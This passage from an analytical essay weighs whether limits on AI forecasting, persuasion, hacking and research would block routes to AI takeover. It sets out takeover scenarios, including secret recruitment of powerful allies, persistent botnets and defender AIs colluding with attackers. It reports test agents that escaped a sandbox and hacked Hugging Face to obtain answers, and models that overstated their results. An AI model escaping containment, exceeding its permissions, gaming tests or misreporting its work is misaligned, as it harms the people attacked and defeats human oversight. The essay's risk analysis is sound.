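*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes a further problem with the market questions. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so a forecaster could do well by copying it. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, none had demonstrably beaten the price. The superforecasters' median and the leading AI system came closest. A tie between them at that level is weak evidence that their judgement is equally good.

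People can forecast more accurately than market prices, however. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races the day before the November 2026 election, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The sample is small, and no AI system took part. Good Judgment says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the leading AI laboratories have not accepted its open invitation to a direct contest, and that Metaculus's professionals are not its Superforecasters, who work in teams using a particular method.

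AI has caught up with very good human forecasters, but it has not yet clearly beaten the best human teams in any contest. The prediction about geopolitical forecasting has held so far.

### Parity at the limit, or on the way past it

AI could be level with the best human forecasters now either because both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or because AI is improving steadily and happens to be passing the human level. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes treating forecasting as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best humans and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. If it goes far beyond that level, people should expect the same in other skills. He expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

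The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between the last two Metaculus seasons is too small to settle whether human forecasters are near the limit. The human baseline is also changing, because human forecasters already use AI for much of their research. If humans and AI improved together, the head-to-head score would stay near zero even if neither was close to the limit.

A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for films, and some people infer from this that forecasting has a low limit. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these percentages refer to root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average Brier score. A small reduction in this error can reflect a good deal of skill. For example, if a simple model treats matches as coin tosses, its error is 0.5. A forecaster who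 could always identify a favourite with a 62% chance of winning would have an error of about 0.485, only 3% lower, but betting on those favourites at even odds would make an average profit of 24% per bet.

Most contests also leave out the kind of forecast that a plan requires. An AI planning a takeover would need to predict what people would do if it took a certain step, and what they would do otherwise. Ordinary questions are only about whether something will happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters. Nobody has rigorously tested AI on forecasts several years ahead either, because the systems are too new.

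AI forecasting is already much cheaper and faster than human forecasting. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. One developer used an AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest. As in persuasion, a system of roughly human quality gained a lot by doing more of the work, until external conditions limited further gains.

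If AI never forecasts better than the best humans, every route to takeover remains possible, because people have carried out coups and conquests with only human foresight. AI would, however, be unable to predict events better than well-advised opponents, and anyone whose risk estimate assumed otherwise should lower it. A low enough ceiling on forecasting would be a powerful objection, since every route to takeover plausibly requires planning, and planning involves forecasting. While it lasts, AI's weakness at conditional forecasts is more reassuring than a ceiling at the level of the best humans would be.

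### What a slight edge in persuasion would buy

AI's lead in the persuasion experiments was only a few points, but a moderate advantage with each person can become a large advantage with a group. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. Suppose a persuader must win over at least three members of a hostile five-person committee, each deciding independently. The chance of success is 16% if each member has a 30% chance of being persuaded, and 46% if each has a 48% chance. Real committee members would know and care more than survey participants, and AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

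An AI might not need to persuade many people if it chose them well. It could find people who already wanted power, help several of them in different countries, and concentrate on whoever made progress. Those who think slight superiority would be enough point to dictators such as Lenin and Napoleon, who gained control of states using only human abilities. Lenin failed for years before he got his opportunity during a war, and an AI could wait too. An AI that many people liked and trusted could also bring together engineers, security experts and politicians who would never otherwise cooperate.

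Successful dictators, like Kokotajlo's conquistadors, are a selected sample, and most people with such ambitions fail. They also depended on armed supporters. Still, the examples show that human-level persuasion can be enough in favourable circumstances, so a ceiling at that level would not rule out this route. It would make success less reliable, and the AI would still have to end up controlling the dictator.

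Critics of the idea reply that while a computer program stays vulnerable to the same trick until someone fixes it, people who hear of a manipulated politician become suspicious of the next one. This makes repeated attempts risky. Suppose that each attempt to recruit a powerful ally has a 5% chance of success, and that each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the whole scheme. An AI that keeps trying will succeed before anyone exposes it about 34% of the time. In this example, better secrecy helps the AI more than better persuasion. Halving the risk of exposure would raise its overall chance of success to 51%, while raising the success rate of each attempt to 7%, a considerable improvement in persuasion, would raise it to only 43%.

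If every party, company and government has a persuasive AI, each can answer the others, so competition would also keep any one of them from gaining much. But Hackenburg and colleagues say that the companies that build the systems could favor one side, even if everyone had equal access, by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The AI systems themselves could also favor one side if the models used by every rival shared an aim that their users didn't know about.

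A persuader also has to reach its target, and identity checks may keep automated accounts out. When the aim is to influence many people, how many see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not reduced its effect in studies so far.

A final objection is that an AI which could persuade people but not do without them would still need them to run power stations, chip factories and armies, so its power would last only while they cooperated. The effects of persuasion faded in the experiments, which suggests that the AI would have to work continually to keep that cooperation, although dictators have kept power for decades through surveillance and fear as well as persuasion. The usual reply is that the AI would use its influence to end the dependence, by convincing people that AI was safe, encouraging them to build robots that could run the economy,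 and then turning on them. Many companies want that automation anyway, so the people who agreed to it would not think they were acting against their own interests.

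## Limits on hacking

Hacking could bring an AI money, information and computing power without anyone's consent, because a computer carries out the commands of whoever controls it. An AI that relied on persuasion would run the risk that people change their minds. Events in 2026 also weakened the case for a low ceiling more in hacking than in any other field.

### Why hacking suits machines

An attacker usually learns within seconds whether a computer break-in has worked, whereas a persuader may never learn whether a listener has changed their mind. Developers can therefore train a model on huge numbers of practice attacks and have software score the results, as they do with mathematics and programming. An attacker can also rehearse in private on a copy of the target's software. An attack that works on one machine will often work on every machine running the same version of that software.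 Thousands of copies of an agent can also try different approaches at once.

Making many hacking attempts helps much more when any target will do than when the attacker needs a particular one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 500 organisations once each has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one. At the same odds, an attacker who needs one particular organisation, such as the ministry that runs a country's missiles, and gets ten attempts before the defenders respond has about a 10% chance. Criminals can take whichever targets turn out to be weak, but an AI trying to take over would need some specific ones.

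The main limit on hacking is the security of the target, because even a perfect hacker can't exploit a flaw that isn't there. The attacker's abilities could also be limited, for example if AI systems always lost track of long operations. A limit at the level of the best human hackers would offer little protection, because human teams have already broken into banks, ministries and power grids, and an AI could run thousands of such teams. To block the routes to takeover that rely on hacking, a limit would have to keep AI out of important systems whose defenders also use AI.

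### What the evaluations measured

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges, where a model has to work through a long chain of attacks without human help. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Both companies have built stronger models since.

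AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026), though it is unclear whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

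The tests leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. The networks are small, the model starts with access to them, and AISI notes that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The risk of detection could matter a great deal in a long operation. If each of 30 steps had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack, only about one attack in five would finish. The results are strong evidence of technical skill but much weaker evidence that a model could stay hidden inside a well-guarded network.

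Companies can monitor and cut off the models they host, but not models whose files anyone can download and run. In AISI's 2025 tests, these open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking. The gap was smaller in later tests, although AISI does not assume that open-weight models will match the best models' most recent gains.

### More flaws found than fixed

Security organisations record publicly reported software flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. A second count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic's programme accounts for only 442 of the entries, which means that many other people are using AI to find flaws.

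Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Because the number of recorded flaws has doubled, roughly twice as many are being exploited, and VulnCheck has added 1,363 to its list of exploited flaws this year. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which counts more strictly, had confirmed 283 exploited flaws this year when NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) appeared, compared with 245 in all of 2025. Flaws found with AI are no more likely than others to be exploited. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck (2026) confirmed the exploitation of 14 out of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%.

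The low share mostly reflects what human criminals find worth doing, so it isn't evidence of a ceiling on AI's ability. In a September 2026 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most cybercriminals are surprisingly low-tech and that their main difficulty is making money from a break-in rather than breaking in. An AI seeking power would not need to make money from every break-in.

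Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Recorded Future, another security firm, puts the average at 72 hours last year and 24 hours this year. The two firms are almost certainly measuring different things, but both found a large drop. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's threat researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study published fixes, which reveal where the flaws were, than to look for unknown flaws. Once a fix is published, users therefore need to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

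Finding a flaw takes much less time than fixing it. Anthropic (2026) publishes the status of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The figures below are for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in many cases without an outside check | 5,087 |
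| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic says human review is the slowest step before reporting. VulnCheck doubts the quality of the findings. Its review of Anthropic's ledger found more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. The maintainer of the file-transfer tool curl confirmed only one of five reported flaws. If VulnCheck is right, some of the flaws in the backlog don't exist, and an attacker with the same tools would also waste time on them.

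A fix protects only the devices that install it, and some devices never get one. The manufacturer of a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration stopped issuing fixes for it in March. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in the controller, and detected the first attempt to exploit them an hour and forty minutes after they appeared in the US government's database.

AI could eventually favour defenders, because they can use it to find flaws in their software before releasing it, and programmers introduce a limited number of flaws. Until people fix the existing flaws, attackers can use the same tools to find them. Narayanan and Kapoor think it plausible that better agents will disrupt the balance between attack and defence, but say that nobody can yet be certain.

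### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company during a test, the episode Christiano compared to a takeover attempt. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block such work. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but according to OpenAI (2026), the agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had worked together for months beforehand. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

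Hugging Face later reconstructed 17,613 actions that the agents took over about four and a half days, beginning on 9 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network six days later, on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times.

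The intrusion did little harm for its scale. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

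A language model that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face flag the intrusion, and AI agents did an analysis in hours that would usually have taken days. But the commercial models that the staff tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use an open-weight model instead, while such safeguards did not hinder the attack.

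### Warning or negligence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, gives the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development. He wrote that the agents had acted as "a fanatically devoted collective" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). He acknowledged that the economic damage was minimal, but thought a more capable group with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. Stuart Russell described the episode as a significant loss of control.

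Many security specialists blamed OpenAI instead. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the hack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said the agents did exactly what OpenAI had trained them to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. Both comments appear in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News (2026).

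OpenAI's negligence may explain how the agents got out of its test environment, but not how they got into Hugging Face, a working company with its own security staff. So even if OpenAI was entirely to blame for the escape, the incident shows that AI can carry out a long attack on a real organisation. It is much weaker evidence that AI could escape from competent containment.

Other organisations have made similar mistakes. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it mistakenly connected models to the internet during tests. In one, a model uploaded malicious software that real systems then installed. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a routine hacking test in July took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. If a government body that specialises in testing dangerous abilities can lose track of its agents, a risk estimate shouldn't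 assume that everyone else will be careful.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept parts of both readings. They think known methods of control, meaning restrictions and monitoring outside the model, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. They also now think they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Because they had underplayed how uneven AI abilities are, they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at fields like cybersecurity.

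Their main recommendation is still to identify particular risks and build defences against each. They think people who regard rogue agents as inherently catastrophic are assuming an endless list of dangers. They single out hacking as urgent because agents can do it autonomously, and they want similar investment in defences against biological and military risks.

Under the route test, specific defences prevent takeover only if together they block every route to it. Narayanan and Kapoor misjudged how quickly AI would improve in one field, so they could also misjudge which defence people will need next. Their case for investing in control is stronger, because control restricts an AI's freedom to act, and an AI needs some of that freedom whichever route it takes.

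They also find it reassuring that the incidents were discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. That is a good reason to expect warnings before a disaster, unless AI becomes good at hiding its actions before it becomes dangerous.

### From hacking to takeover

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He suggested it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without safeguards. Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. His forecast concerns what a swarm might be able to do, and a swarm could hold much of the internet for a while without gaining permanent control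 over humanity.

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. But a swarm of AI agents could do great harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that compromising a few widely used software suppliers would be enough to have a global impact. In 2024, a single faulty update from one security firm accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

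#### Computing power

An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its programs are small, but AI agents need a large model and the hardware to run it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls this dependence a "leash" that earlier botnets never had, since a company can cut off a model it hosts and anyone running an open-weight model has to pay for computing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, adds that few places can host the most capable models, so they can't yet spread freely from machine to machine.

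Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responds that an agent could rent computing power or use it without the owner's knowledge, and its developer could then no longer switch it off. Smaller models are also becoming more capable. The need for hardware makes a large swarm of agents easier to find and stop today, but it may do less to contain a small group later.

#### Repair

Keeping control of hijacked computers is harder than gaining it. Suppose each hijacked computer leads to β more hijackings a day when nearly all the rest are vulnerable, and defenders clean a fraction γ of the hijacked computers each day. In the simplest model of a disease that people can catch repeatedly, the hijacked share of vulnerable computers settles at 1 − γ/β, or at zero if γ is at least β. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, the botnet ends up with 80% of the vulnerable computers. If defenders use AI to clean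 40% a day, it keeps only 20%, and if they clean half, it dies out.

This model assumes that a cleaned computer is as vulnerable as before. If the repair also closes the flaw, attackers need a steady supply of new flaws to keep their network. AI can help defenders too. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that software companies were releasing fixes much faster, and that one security supplier's latest release contained over five times as many fixes as usual. But schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to install fixes and build defences.

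People can also disconnect a system, as Hugging Face did when it cut off the agents' access. Disconnecting a bank or a hospital would itself cause harm, so its managers might hesitate, and an AI could try to stay hidden until the systems it controlled were too important to turn off. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show whether an AI could do this, because hiding was not the agents' goal.

#### Control on the ground

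An AI that controlled a country's computers would not necessarily control its territory. Clubic mentions the sabotage of refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets, which France attributes to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attackers could spoil the food but couldn't make the staff obey them. Similarly, an AI that shut down a country's power stations would do enormous damage, but people would still hold the stations and could repair them by hand. Hacking is better suited to sabotage, theft and spying than to governing. An AI would come closer to control if armies had already connected large numbers of weapons to networks it could enter.

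These limits make it unlikely that an AI could take over by hacking alone, but they don't refute the takeover argument. If an AI combined hacking with other methods, hacking might only have to supply money, secrets or computing power for the other steps. The AI could steal these from badly defended companies without breaking into a missile command. The limits are therefore a strong reason to lower an estimate of takeover risk that rests mainly on a sudden seizure of the internet, and a weaker reason to lower one in which hacking supports persuasion, research or weapons design.

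Agents can also make up for weak hacking with other skills, such as social engineering. Tricking people into giving access or information can work even when the software has no flaws. In AISI tests described by Hindustan Times, models from Anthropic and OpenAI turned to social engineering, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 recorded actions of this kind.

The AIs that defend a network might also share the attackers' goals. They must be able to inspect traffic, change settings and shut machines down, so they could let the attackers in or take control themselves without hacking anything.

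## Limits on research and self-improvement

An AI that is bad at hacking or persuasion may not stay limited by that weakness, because research can remove it or work around it. Someone could find a better way to train models in persuasion, or invent a sensor that makes breaking into a network unnecessary. A lasting limit on research would therefore help preserve every other limit, which may otherwise be temporary.

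In the earlier example with four routes, a cap on AI's research ability directly closes only the route that combines research with production. But it can also help keep other routes closed, because caps on persuasion and planning last only until someone discovers how to lift them. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance each year of discovering how to remove a weakness. The chance that the weakness survives five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If AI doubles the pace of research, five years include ten years' worth of attempts, and the chance falls to about 11%.

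Research can't remove every limit. For example, nobody will discover how to beat an opponent who makes no mistakes at noughts and crosses. A cap on AI's own research wouldn't stop its other abilities from improving, because human researchers are already improving them, but it would limit that improvement to roughly a human pace.

### When progress speeds up

Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. Bostrom's takeover story uses six superpowers, but Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that the explosion needs only the abilities that improve intelligence. If so, critics only have to show that those few abilities are hard to improve, because then there would be no explosion, however good the machine is at everything else.

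Bostrom's model of the process is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a system puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, because a system will make the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by a constant amount each year, so there is no intelligence explosion.

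Intelligence has no unit, but we can measure ability by research output, so that a system with twice the ability does twice as much research in a month. Progress speeds up if each doubling of ability takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third less than seven. Ten doublings, which make the system about a thousand times as productive, take under four years. If each further doubling takes 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months, the third almost 19, and all ten take 33 years.

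| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time it takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same (Bostrom's explosive case) | Half | 2 years |
| 1.5 times | Three-quarters | 3.8 years |
| Twice (constant recalcitrance) | The same | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | One and a quarter times | 33 years |
| Four times (Benthall's rising recalcitrance) | Twice | About 1,000 years |

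A modest change in how quickly ideas become harder to find makes the difference between a few years and a few decades. Ability keeps growing without a ceiling in all of these cases, even the last, so rising difficulty limits the speed of progress but not the level it finally reaches. Speed matters a great deal for takeover, because slow progress gives people time to react and rivals time to catch up.

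### Data, hardware and harder ideas

Benthall tries to show that difficulty would in fact rise, using prediction as his example because he thinks better prediction is part of any gain in intelligence. He considers four ways for a system to predict better:

- calculating more accurately, which has a limit because nothing beats a perfect calculation;
- calculating faster, which its hardware limits;
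- starting from better assumptions, which it can't do by thought alone, because it needs data to tell which assumptions are better;
- getting better data, which it has to collect from the world.

He concludes that a self-improving system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that it couldn't get either just by rewriting its own code. He admits the argument is not decisive.

The argument is a good one for a system that has only its own code, but real AI systems belong to companies that keep buying them chips and data. In some fields a system can also produce its own data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. A mathematics model can write its own problems and have software check the proofs. AI systems have no comparable way to learn how a particular cabinet would react to an ultimatum, so a shortage of data is more likely to hold them back in dealing with people than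 in mathematics. Nothing can beat a perfect calculation, but present systems could be far from that limit.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that there is no good reason to expect it to become orders of magnitude more intelligent soon afterwards. His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The research effort needed to double the capacity of computer chips rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chollet likewise argued in a 2017 essay that science advances at a steady pace despite ever greater effort.

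The 18-fold rise in research effort for chips was spread over about 21 doublings, one every two years, so each doubling took only about 14% more work than the one before. Human engineers did that work, and better chips did little to increase their number. If AI systems running on the chips did the research instead, each doubling would also increase the supply of researchers. Progress would accelerate if each doubling raised research output by more than 14%. Thorstad's figures show that ideas became harder to find, but not that the difficulty would grow faster than the supply of AI researchers.

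Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess programs. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the scale, and he is right to ask people who predict an intelligence explosion which scale they mean.

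His argument from bottlenecks is stronger. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. If AI makes those nine-tenths ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 5.3 times as fast. This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion that takes days. It is a weaker objection to one that takes years, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

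Thorstad adds that rapid growth seldom lasts. He cites a 1960 model of world population that extrapolated the existing trend to an infinite population in 2026. Similarly, on the figures in Bostrom's model of AI, which include help from human researchers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Such growth must stop eventually, but it may not stop soon. Forecasters expect world population to level off at around 11 billion, nearly seven times its size in 1900. If AI progress levelled off after a comparable rise, people might already be unable to control it.

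### Research that software can check

In mathematics, AI is clearly no longer capped at the human level. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard approximations is intractable, under the usual assumptions about what computers can do. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

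Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP means that some quantities are simple to define but can't be computed by any reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications. One of them is the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant. Software can check versions of both proofs.

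*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count by djbinder on LessWrong (December 2026), found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been settled in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a year. Many mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, so the relevant comparison is with the whole profession.

Although a proof of VP ≠ VNP gives nobody military power, the results matter for takeover because they show that AI can go well beyond the best humans in work that requires new ideas, at least where software can check the answers. Software can also check answers in programming, which makes up much of AI research.

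METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this kind of work by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

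The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the average time that successful humans took as a task's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times, including the attempts in which humans failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if the humans who tried the harder tasks were more skilled, but this possible bias remains untested.

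The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically marked answers. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that the trend extends to all research.

### Research that needs judgement

AI does much worse when nobody can check its answers quickly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

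Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's more direct test of self-improvement. Models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't match the human method. They already knew of it, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

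The test is hard, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked. Human researchers also have many ideas that fail, most of which never appear in a paper. Another human team with the same budget and the same few hints might have done no better than 15%. These models could not reliably produce a successful invention on demand, but the result doesn't measure how far they are from a typical researcher.

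Peter Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) compared agents with human researchers by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, internet access, computing power and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

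The agents could read the literature, set up machines and run hundreds of experiments, but they struggled to decide what to do. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of the team, says that the agents proposed directions the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them because of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automatic reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of doing new work. Both agents spent less than half of their money.

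Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, stopping early with most of the budget left is a mistake on any approach, so the agents' mistakes don't look like a matter of taste.

These failures may also matter outside research. Every route to takeover against human opposition plausibly requires an AI to choose among uncertain plans, notice when one is failing and switch to another. The agents' poor judgement may extend to plans of that kind, but it would matter much less for takeover if it came only from a lack of training in how to write papers.

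### Research inside the companies

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, which exceeded the March rate on tasks half as long. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning.

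These figures can be reconciled with METR's 27 hours, because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may need only a tenth as long. That would reduce 27 hours to 2.7, which is close to what OpenAI found. The gap is larger at higher standards of reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. A company can tolerate a 50% failure rate if staff check the results, but an AI researching in secret could not ask staff to check its work.

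The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but is also very unsure of that number.

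Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam says Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

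Even if AI has doubled the pace, the doubling could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a reader considered a case in which coding and other work each take half of researchers' time. If neither can replace the other, even instant coding can't more than double output. A similar calculation would reconcile METR's estimate with reports from Anthropic employees that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. If they did 55% of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, their overall pace would only double. METR regards the employees' reports as very weak evidence.

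The future pace of research should help distinguish the two cases. If AI can do only half of the work, the pace should stay near twice the old rate until AI learns to do the other half, but if the growth condition holds, it should keep rising. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a simple extrapolation that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, but accepts that some bottleneck could still prevent it. The most likely bottleneck is the agents' weakness at choosing and directing research.

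### Experiments that take time

A program can check a proof in seconds, but a trial of a new crop takes a growing season. Doctors have to follow patients for two years to learn whether a drug prevents relapse for that long. A more intelligent experimenter can choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but can't shorten that wait.

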